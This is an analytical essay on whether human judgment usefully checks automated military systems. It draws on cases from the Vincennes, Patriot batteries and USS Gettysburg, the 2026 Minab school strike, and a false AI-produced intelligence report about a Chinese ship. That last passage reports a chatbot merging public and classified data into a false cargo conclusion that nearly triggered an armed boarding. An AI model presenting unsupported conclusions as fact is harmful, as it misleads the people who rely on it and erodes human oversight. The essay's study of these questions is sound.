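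The record does not support some later accounts that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. A console operator gave the track its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". The Mode III code did not establish that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent such codes and sometimes followed commercial routes. The crew therefore had no correct recommendation to override, but they misreported accurate measurements that were more consistent with an airliner.

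Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreporting mattered. Crowe thought the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer system for tactical information, he might not have fired. If Fogarty is right, the people between the radar and the captain made the decision worse. The case is evidence against the second premise of the safeguard argument, that a person's sense that something is wrong corresponds to real errors. The coordinator felt strongly that the aircraft was dangerous, and accurate data in front of him did not change his mind.

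### Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that automatically classifies what its radar detects. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Patriot crew's display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them.

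The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. ARI's figure of less than ten seconds for a Patriot operator in 2003 does not fit this case. The inquiry's figure is better supported for the Tornado because inquiry members had witness statements from American personnel and the aircraft's data recorder.

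The false label resulted from several faults that happened to coincide:

- **Classification:** The computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought that they should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq.
- **The Tornado's IFF:** It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The inquiry thought that the power supply had probably failed, and found that the cockpit might not show such failures.
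- **The battery's IFF:** It could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Communications:** The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about friendly aircraft nearby.

The crew then followed their army training, which had taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised against generic threats but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If they had doubted the system enough to wait, it would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

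Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shoot-down had no single cause (Caplin, 2004).

In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three. SpaceNews reported its findings that the Patriot had too much autonomy, that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, and that the systems for telling friend from foe had worked poorly. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance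 in Iraq*, the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on air and missile defence for more than 35 years and had a leading role in the army's own inquiry. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that the crews trusted the automation uncritically. His publisher's summary attributes the shoot-downs more broadly to a "complex mix of human and machine failures" (CNAS, 2017).

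It is fair to say that the crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the system uncritically, but it is less clear that they were individually biased. By Jovchevski's definition, a person shows automation bias only if she could reasonably have obtained evidence against the advice. This crew had a broken communications chain, an aircraft that gave no IFF reply, and a minute to decide. The army had left them without much of that evidence and had trained them not to look for it. The excessive trust came as much from their training and the firing doctrine as from the operators themselves.

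The panel's figures also show that the system's overall success could be misleading. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the panel judged their performance a "substantial success", as Fox News reported. But two of the 11 targets they destroyed, or about 18%, were friendly aircraft. The illustrative hunch used earlier arises for 60% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. If 18% of the labels that led crews to fire were wrong, an officer with such hunches would have been right about 57% of the time when doubting a label. Eleven targets are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they do suggest that a crew with even moderately good hunches had something to gain by acting on them.

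The safeguard argument first assumes that operators will notice when something is wrong, and these crews did not. Giving them a larger part in choosing targets, as the Defense Science Board wanted, would have helped little by itself. An operator who has never practised recognising false alarms and cannot see the friendly traffic will usually approve what the computer proposes, even if the procedure requires her to take several manual steps.

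### USS *Gettysburg*, 21–22 December 2024

By 2024 Aegis crews could see much more than the crew of the *Vincennes* could, including the identities that friendly aircraft sent over a data link. The *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. On 21 December the carrier's jets attacked targets in Yemen, and the country's Houthi rebels responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected.

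At 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, the *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The second jet's pilot saw the explosion and then a missile turning towards him. "Give it one more second," he told his colleague, with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times.

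The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown" contacts, and the crew believed they were cruise missiles (The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16, the data link, had been deteriorating for weeks and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, such as showing out-of-date replies and failing to match a reply to the right track.

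A new team took over the watch while the jets were on their way back, and its members did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning (The Washington Times, 2025). An aircraft that gives no friendly reply is more likely to be an enemy if IFF is working, but a missing reply is almost no evidence if it isn't. The crew treated the missing reply as evidence because they had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were in order.

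They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, anything still approaching the carrier would have been suspect, so each false belief made the other more convincing. The cruiser had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen, and many of its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return. Commanders had then sent more of the jets to intercept drones, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors. A helicopter landing on the *Gettysburg* had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shooting, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty.

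Crews who had worked together for longer might have asked the right question. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

If the contacts had been cruise missiles, the captain would have had perhaps a minute or two to respond, much as Riley did on HMS *Gloucester*. But the *Gettysburg*'s crew had had weeks to learn that their IFF system was unreliable and hours to find out when the jets were due. The shortage of time at the end mattered so much because they had not used those weeks and hours.

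Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. The War Zone quotes their finding that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known, and criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The navy's official summary also cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning people did not speak up firmly enough (U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

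At 11:25 a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that a track others had identified as a cruise missile now appeared as friendly. The clearest warning followed, when someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then people had good evidence that the identification was wrong, but no clear command reached the person who could act on it.

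The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shoot-down, which is hard to reconcile with the faults the investigators listed. A senior officer told reporters that the problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the navy had found other faults in the Aegis software. It has since spent more than $55 million on corrections. A new captain would therefore have had the same misleading display, and so would captains elsewhere in the fleet.

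The fourth premise, that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's, failed here. The people and the display were missing the same information about which aircraft were friendly. There was independent evidence in the flight plan and on the carrier's radio circuits, and the investigators blamed the crew for not using it. So this was partly a case of over-trust too, but the *Gettysburg*'s crew had been misled about the condition of the equipment they trusted.

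### Cases still under investigation

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. The U.S. Central Command statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms these facts, attributes the shoot-down to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says that the cause is under investigation. Unnamed sources suspect at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. It is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. New Lines linked the incident to the dangers of AI, but nobody has established that a machine recommended firing. The same is true of an American F-16 whose pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton,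 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

### Different failures need different remedies

| | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the equipment showed | A climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which operators had labelled an F-14 | An anti-radiation missile | "Unknown" contacts |
| What the people believed | An F-14 was diving to attack | The display was right | Cruise missiles were approaching, and all friendly jets had landed |
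| Time to decide | Under four minutes, with less than one at the end | About one minute | Probably a minute or two |
| Main failure | People misread accurate data | People trusted a wrong label | People and display lacked the same data |
| Premise that failed | The feeling tracks real errors | The person notices | The evidence is independent |

No general instruction about how far to trust machines would have prevented all three mistakes. Trusting the computer's data over colleagues' reports would have helped aboard the *Vincennes* in 1988, but it would have made the Patriot crew even readier to fire, and the *Gettysburg*'s captain would still not have known that his IFF was broken. An officer who learned from the Patriot cases to distrust her display might have ignored the one correct source aboard the *Vincennes*.

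A particular check might have helped in each case. Rogers's adviser needed to look at his own console for a second or two, the Patriot crew needed to wait for the aircraft's path to change, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew needed to ask the carrier before firing whether its jets were all aboard. Intuition could have prompted any of these checks, but so could a written rule or a better display. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens that Rogers had been watching, and Crowe suggested that they also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which was the decisive fact in that case.

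More time would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. The Patriot system would probably have corrected its own label. On the *Vincennes*, an extra minute might have allowed someone to check the altitude, but the men who believed the aircraft was descending had already had contrary readings for several minutes. On the *Gettysburg*, more time looking at the same screen would have helped little unless someone had also used the radio.

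Later officers could also draw different lessons about blame from the inquiries. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to verify his reports, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn. The Patriot crew were cleared of negligence, whereas the navy publicly condemned the *Gettysburg* captain's decision. An officer who has read the latest of these reports may hesitate longer over an unknown contact, which is an improvement only if she uses the time to check it.

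### The holds of fire that nobody investigates

Defenders of human judgment can reasonably object that these cases are a biased sample. Navies hold inquiries when someone shoots down the wrong aircraft, but when an officer doubts a label and holds fire, and an airliner flies on, there is usually nothing to investigate. The academic literature has the same bias. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, examines the Iran Air and Patriot cases together with the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, all of them disasters. The fame of these accidents can make hunches look less reliable than they are, just as the fame of Petrov and Riley may make them look more reliable.

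The same records give the objection some support. American ships challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the *Vincennes* fired, evidently without a comparable disaster. The day before, USS *Halsey* had warned away an Iranian F-14 that its crew considered a possible threat. Rogers himself rightly held fire at 20 miles, though he later reversed that decision. In the Red Sea, the Houthis had tried to attack American forces more than 200 times by the end of 2024. The *Gettysburg* did not fire on the third jet. If the IFF fault existed across the fleet, crews on other ships may have met unmarked friendly aircraft and recognised them.

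But we can't tell from these holds how good the crews' judgment was. Even if none of the 150 challenges led to a mistaken shot, the true rate of such mistakes could have been as high as about 2%. Only two of the challenged aircraft were airliners, so the month provides almost no evidence of how crews treated an airliner they found suspicious. Many holds also involve no override, because the officer and the equipment agree that the aircraft is harmless. Crews on other ships with the IFF fault may have caught the errors, or they may never have had jets returning during an attack.

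The two Patriot shoot-downs in Iraq don't show how well crews caught the system's errors, because that also depends on how many false "missile" labels for friendly aircraft they rejected. Suppose crews received 20 such labels, rejected 18 and fired on two. They would have caught 90% of the errors, and their vetoes would have done much to keep the toll low. If they received only two and fired on both, they would have caught none.

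Wrong decisions to hold fire also leave a record, at least when the ship is hit, so the official files are not biased only against people who fire. They lack correct decisions of both kinds. Navies could recover some of these from the data that Aegis ships already record, which Fogarty's team used to reconstruct seven minutes of one morning after 290 people had died. Analysts could take the tapes from several hundred uneventful watches, work out what each doubtful track had been, and find those the ship had mislabelled. They could then count how often the crew corrected the label, how often they left it alone because the aircraft never came close, and how often they prepared to fire.

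## Whether intuition keeps up as sensors and algorithms become more complex

Old recordings can show how well crews judged the equipment they had at the time, but navies keep replacing that equipment. One argument holds that officers' intuition becomes less dependable as displays combine more sensors and software learns its own rules from data. Others expect people to matter more, not less. The argument for decline has five premises:

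1. Displays that combine many sensors hide the raw cues from which intuition learns.
2. Software that learns from data makes mistakes unlike human ones.
3. Frequent updates make an officer's experience of the software obsolete.
4. Automation takes away the practice that intuition needs.
5. The person and the machine depend on the same data, so they make the same mistakes.

### What a combined display leaves out

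During the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). An analyst who used to notice when two of those systems disagreed may now see only a single symbol on a map.

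Klein thinks Michael Riley's hunch aboard HMS *Gloucester* depended on noticing that the missile came out of the radar clutter farther from the coast than returning bombers did. Software that followed the contact through the clutter, or drew its path back to the shore, would have removed that cue.

But Riley would hardly have needed the cue if his display had given him the contact's height at once. Combining sensors can show operators directly what they would otherwise have to infer from a faint cue. Raw data also don't guarantee good judgment, since the *Vincennes* crew had accurate altitudes on their consoles and misreported them. Officers can also learn to recognise patterns on a processed display, provided the processing stays the same.

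Officers lose the most when a display hides conflicts between sensors. Suppose one radar puts an aircraft at 2,000 feet and another puts it at 9,000. If the screen shows only a best estimate, the officer misses an important warning that at least one radar is wrong.

### Mistakes no person would make

The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a robot in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers had spent days teaching its software to detect people, but it failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who then tried to approach it unseen. Two of them somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

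An officer learns from her colleagues which cases people find hard, such as a distant aircraft or a poor radar return, so she will be most suspicious of the software in those cases. If it handles them well but fails on something a child could identify, she will be suspicious in the wrong cases.

However, a bizarre error is easy to catch for anyone who can see the original scene. A sentry watching the robot's camera would have noticed a cardboard box moving towards him, but one who saw only the words "no contacts" would not have. When a machine makes errors that a person wouldn't, a human check can be more useful, because the two are less likely to fail on the same case. This is a good reason to let the officer see the picture as well as the label.

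Bad conditions can also make the software much less accurate. Air Force Times reports Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed since then, so these figures don't describe its current accuracy. If a machine were wrong 70% of the time in a snowstorm, the illustrative hunch used earlier, which arises for 60% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones, would be right 93% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because the officer would also see less clearly in the snow.

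### Updates and lost practice

If an officer stands one watch a day and sees an error in one of every ten, and the navy updates the software every month, she will see about three errors from each version. That is far too few for her to develop an intuition for how that version fails.

After an update, though, she still understands air traffic and knows about faults outside the software, such as an unreliable identification system or an old flight schedule. The navy could run each new version on recorded tracks before installing it and show crews which labels had changed. Crews might learn more about the new version from an hour with those tracks than from a month at sea.

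The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an older worry, the loss of practice, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave the rest to operators, who get little practice but must take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant draw on skills they gained by running it by hand, and that their successors will lack that experience.

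Later studies support part of this. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors looking for precancerous bowel growths at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%. The researchers did not assign clinics at random to use AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

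Neither study measured hunches or tested military crews. The skill that fades may also differ from the one needed to override a machine. A sailor who can no longer plot a course on paper may still be good at recognising a late airliner. The pilots' trouble with failed instruments is more worrying, because an officer needs to notice when a source the software relies on has gone wrong. Crews can slow the decline by identifying tracks by hand during quiet watches, so how much skill they lose depends partly on how a navy uses their time.

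### How shared data defeat a second opinion

Changes to displays and training can weaken the other four premises, but they do little about wrong data that both the person and the machine rely on. Suppose the software mislabels 5% of tracks, and the officer fails to catch 20% of its errors. If her misses are unrelated to the causes of those errors, both fail on 5% × 20%, or 1%, of tracks.

Now suppose half of the software's errors come from data that also mislead her, such as an out-of-date flight schedule they both use. Both fail on all of those tracks, which make up 2.5% of the total. They also both fail on a fifth of the software's remaining errors, which adds 0.5%. Both therefore fail on 3% of tracks, three times as many as before, although the software is no less accurate.

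The same reasoning shows which improvements would help. These are the results for 1,000 tracks:

| | Software's errors | Errors she catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her misses are independent of the software's errors | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Half of the errors come from shared bad data | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| As above, but she catches every other error | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Half from shared bad data, but an independent source reveals half of those | 50 | 30 | 20 |
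| Better software, but the same bad data | 30 | 4 | 26 |

Perfect attention would let the officer catch five more errors, while a second source that covers only half of the bad data would let her catch ten more. The last row assumes that new software removes 20 of the 25 errors that did not come from bad data. The ship is better off, but the officer now catches only four errors in 1,000 tracks. If she also rejected one correct label in ten, she would make 97 wrong overrides along with those four correct ones.

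As engineers fix the software's own mistakes, bad data cause a larger share of the remaining errors, and a person reading the same data is least able to notice these. This shift, rather than the algorithm's complexity in itself, is the problem for intuition.

The calculation assumes that shared data mislead her completely, which is often too pessimistic. She may read the same radar returns differently from the software, or know from a radio call that the schedule has changed. No one knows what share of errors mislead both her and the software in any real military system. Two incidents from 2026 suggest that the share can be large when the error enters long before the final decision.

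### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. AP reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than ten years ago.

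No official findings were public by late September. In the summer, President Trump said of the attack, "I don't think it was us," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would release its report "when the appropriate time is right." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. An unnamed official quoted by Egypt Independent said investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the failures went back years.

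Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. One told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but that the information had not reached the people who develop targets. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of American reporting, adds that the analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that also describes a missed note and unconnected systems. According to a *New York Times* account in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command.

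*CNN* (Σγούρδου, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article about the American broadcaster's investigation, reports that military personnel ignored broader warnings about old information in the database. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told AP that cuts under Hegseth had stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said it was well known when he worked there that the list was out of date.

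More time for the final review would probably not have saved the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the military usually handles targets that planners choose well in advance. Analysts have built up Central Command's target list over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. People review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason for doubt. Their records agreed with each other, so they lacked the kind of mismatch that prompts a hunch.

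Yet evidence from outside those records was easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that a local business listing included the school, and that satellite images from the preceding months showed playground markings. According to CCTV, images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A reviewer with a reason to look at these images, or a rule requiring it, could have recognised a school without special intuition.

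### What Maven had to do with it

Early critics blamed AI for choosing the school as a target. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to have been the cause. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the target. Defense One (2026) explained that Claude was only one component of the Maven system.

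In September, Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike on an Iranian school, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's report, mentions only AI as a cause in its headline. According to CCTV, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence.

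These accounts can be reconciled. People could have relied too much on Maven even if it did not choose the school. If the staff thought the software was checking the age of the records, and the company thought this was the military's job, then nobody was checking. A human error would then have gone uncorrected because people trusted the software.

The Pentagon has since extended Maven to logistics, supply chains, budgeting and other work, and all of its combatant commands use the system. Connecting databases could help prevent another Minab, because a note like the analyst's from 2019 might then reach the people who choose targets. But it also spreads mistakes further. A planner may notice when separate records conflict, but if every system draws on the same wrong record, there is no conflict to notice. To connect its databases without this risk, the military would need to record where each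 fact came from, how old it is, and which sources dispute it.

### The Chinese ship

An AI chatbot had a clearer part in the plan to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the same war. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on four unnamed people, describes an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapon. The report "immediately set off alarm bells." Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

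The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials stopped the operation.

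They stopped it after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that officials determined that AI had produced the report's contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Nobody has said publicly why they looked again, so it is unclear whether a hunch played any part. The ship's actual cargo is also unknown, though one of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false".

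The commanders who first read the report apparently did not know that a machine was involved, so they had little chance of a useful hunch about it. The report's format was also misleading. In the past, a properly laid-out intelligence report was a fair sign that a trained person had weighed the evidence. Once software can produce the same layout in seconds, the format is no longer such a sign, and an experienced reader who trusts it may be more easily fooled than a newcomer who never learned to.

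CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated material. Labeling the AI-generated parts of a report would at least let the reader know what she was judging, but someone would still have to check the original evidence to find out whether the cargo was real.

### Options that never reach the screen

In both cases, the officers could at least have refused the proposed action, but an officer can't override a decision she never sees. Suppose a ship's software examines 1,000 radar contacts and hides 200 that it classifies as birds or waves, but four of the 200 are drones. The officer could judge all 800 contacts on her screen correctly and still miss all four drones. For those errors, *h*, the chance that a mistake gives her a hunch, is zero.

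A list of options can have the subtler effect of narrowing what an officer considers. Maven can suggest possible targets and help personnel rank ways of attacking them, according to Albergotti. An officer who receives three ways to strike a building may spend her time comparing weapons. She can reject all three, but the list does not prompt her to ask whether the building is a target at all, or whether to wait a day for a newer photograph.

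Designers could add "wait" and "get another source" to every list, and show the second most likely identification beside the first. They could also let crews inspect a random sample of what the software filtered out. Checking fifty hidden contacts a week would show, over several months, roughly how often the filter hides something that matters, though it would not reveal every drone. Crews would have to do this on quiet watches, since nobody has time to search through birds and waves during an attack.

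### Why better machines might make people more valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw the opposite conclusion from the spread of military AI. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) starts from the economics of complements, goods that people use together. When flights become cheaper, more people travel, and hotel rooms at the destination become more valuable. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, in the sense of using available data to fill in missing information. A military that can make many more predictions needs more good data and clear judgment to make them useful.

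War often provides neither reliable data nor clear goals. The enemy hides and deceives, conditions change, and commanders may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. A business can train software on millions of similar sales and easily define its goal as more profit, whereas an air-defence commander has few real attacks to learn from and must weigh the risk to her ship against the risk of shooting down an airliner. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect greater reliance on AI to make the human element in war "even more important, not less", and to bring more uncertainty and organisational friction.

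The Minab strike fits their argument well. Software that could process thousands of targets made the accuracy of each record more important, and the military had cut staff whose work included keeping the no-strike lists current. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war's first 38 days. At that rate, a fault in one record in 1,000 would cause a mistaken strike about every three days.

But "judgment" in their argument mainly means deciding what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be, not sensing that a label is wrong. Their case supports paying for people who maintain data, set goals and decide when a machine is suitable. It gives much less support to relying on an officer's hunch about one track. Good judgment may also be worth more in an automated war because it is scarce, so its higher value does not show that any particular officer has more of it.

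James Johnson makes a stronger claim for intuition itself. His paper *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) builds on the work of John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decisions as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson thinks orientation is the most important stage, whereas many readers of Boyd take his lesson to be that the faster side wins. In orientation, a commander makes sense of what she observes by drawing on her experience, her culture and the situation around her. Without it, more or faster observations have limited meaning.

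Johnson argues that software lacks this kind of understanding, and that its predictions get worse when data are biased, manipulated or sparse, as they are for nuclear war. He also points out that an enemy reacts, so a pattern may stop holding once the enemy notices it. He expects armed forces to rush to adopt AI for fear of falling behind, and to need "commanders' intuition, latitude, and flexibility" to deal with the resulting surprises.

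His case is most persuasive for broad decisions when there is some time to think. A commander who knows that a rival government is about to begin peace talks may see that attacking today makes no sense, even if the software shows a perfect target. Petrov's reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles was this kind of orientation, and it came from general knowledge of war rather than practice at recognising real attacks.

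The argument is weaker for a feeling about a single track. The officer lacks experience of nuclear war just as the software lacks data on it, so the officer has had no more chance to learn its patterns. Johnson himself draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems in which a fault in one part quickly affects others. Perrow doubted that giving more authority to people lower down would prevent such accidents, because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. A battlefield commander, who sees only one part of such a system, would have the same difficulty.

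### Doubts about any special human advantage

Hill and Gerras, the Army War College professors who doubt that war can teach reliable intuition, go further in War Room and question whether people have any permanent advantage over machines. They distinguish three meanings of intuition. The first is a supposed spiritual access to truths that machines cannot reach, a belief that no experiment could count against. The second is the gut feeling that evolution gave us, which they say developed for a very different world and often misleads. The third is expert intuition, which they accept can be excellent in a stable environment with good feedback.

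They mainly argue that expert intuition is least reliable in complicated and uncertain situations, the same ones in which people supposedly do better than machines. They quote Kahneman's observation that leaders say they turn to intuition especially when a situation seems highly uncertain. They add that newer AI can learn from few examples, and that a machine can survive and learn from a mistake that would kill an officer. They want armed forces to treat the superiority of human judgment as a theory to test, though they do not conclude that it is always inferior.

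In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They have to judge the van by its movements, its timing and whether it behaves unlike local traffic. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, programmers can in principle put them into a model, and that if they are not, the soldier's feeling is no basis for a decision about life and death.

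Programmers can include a cue in a model only after somebody has identified it, and the neonatal nurses in Klein's research relied on signs that no textbook listed. For a while, a person may therefore use a helpful cue that the model lacks. Once researchers have learned the cue from that person, though, a formula will usually apply it more consistently. On this view, hunches are valuable partly because a navy could record and investigate them, then use the good ones to improve its software.

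Defenders of human control often reply that war is too unpredictable for any model. Santoro answers that unfamiliar situations are just as hard for people. If software trained on extensive data cannot interpret a situation, he sees no reason to expect better from a tired operator who has seconds to decide.

He is right that novelty gives the operator no special ability to identify the van. It may still help her recognise that she cannot identify it, as Klein's firefighter recognised that something was wrong in the hot, quiet house. A model may confidently label something unlike anything in its training data. But engineers can build software that flags unfamiliar inputs, so the operator's advantage may not last.

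Santoro rejects relying on an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". His criticism therefore does not apply to an officer who has heard a radio call that the software never received.

He would have commanders decide beforehand how many missed threats and how many mistaken attacks they are willing to risk. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of second-guessing single decisions. This can be much easier than judging one track. Suppose 95% of friendly aircraft normally answer a ship's identification query. The crew can learn little from one silent aircraft. But if eight out of 20 known friendly aircraft fail to answer in a day, something has almost certainly changed, because eight or more would fail by chance only about three times in a million. The crew could see this from a running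 count, without intuition. People watching for breakdowns can still have the same lapses of attention as people watching single labels, so software should keep the count and sound the alarm.

### What keeps a human check useful

Four measures could help an officer as systems become more complicated, and the military evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | What it could correct | Evidence from military settings |
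|---|---|---|
| An independent sensor or source | Errors from shared data | Real incidents, but no controlled trial of overrides |
| Visible system health | Misplaced trust in a faulty source | Accidents in which it was missing |
| Explanations | Blind acceptance and blind rejection | An experiment on willingness to follow advice |
| Training on the machine's failures | Poor recognition of errors | A small experiment on a related task |

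The case for an independent source is the strongest, because such a source can reveal errors that closer attention cannot. In 1979 American officials exposed a false nuclear alarm by checking raw satellite data that the training tape had not affected, and going back to the original intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. These are two single cases, and successes like them are more likely to be remembered than failures. In a fast engagement, the second source must already be on the screen, because an officer with 30 seconds has no time to look for it.

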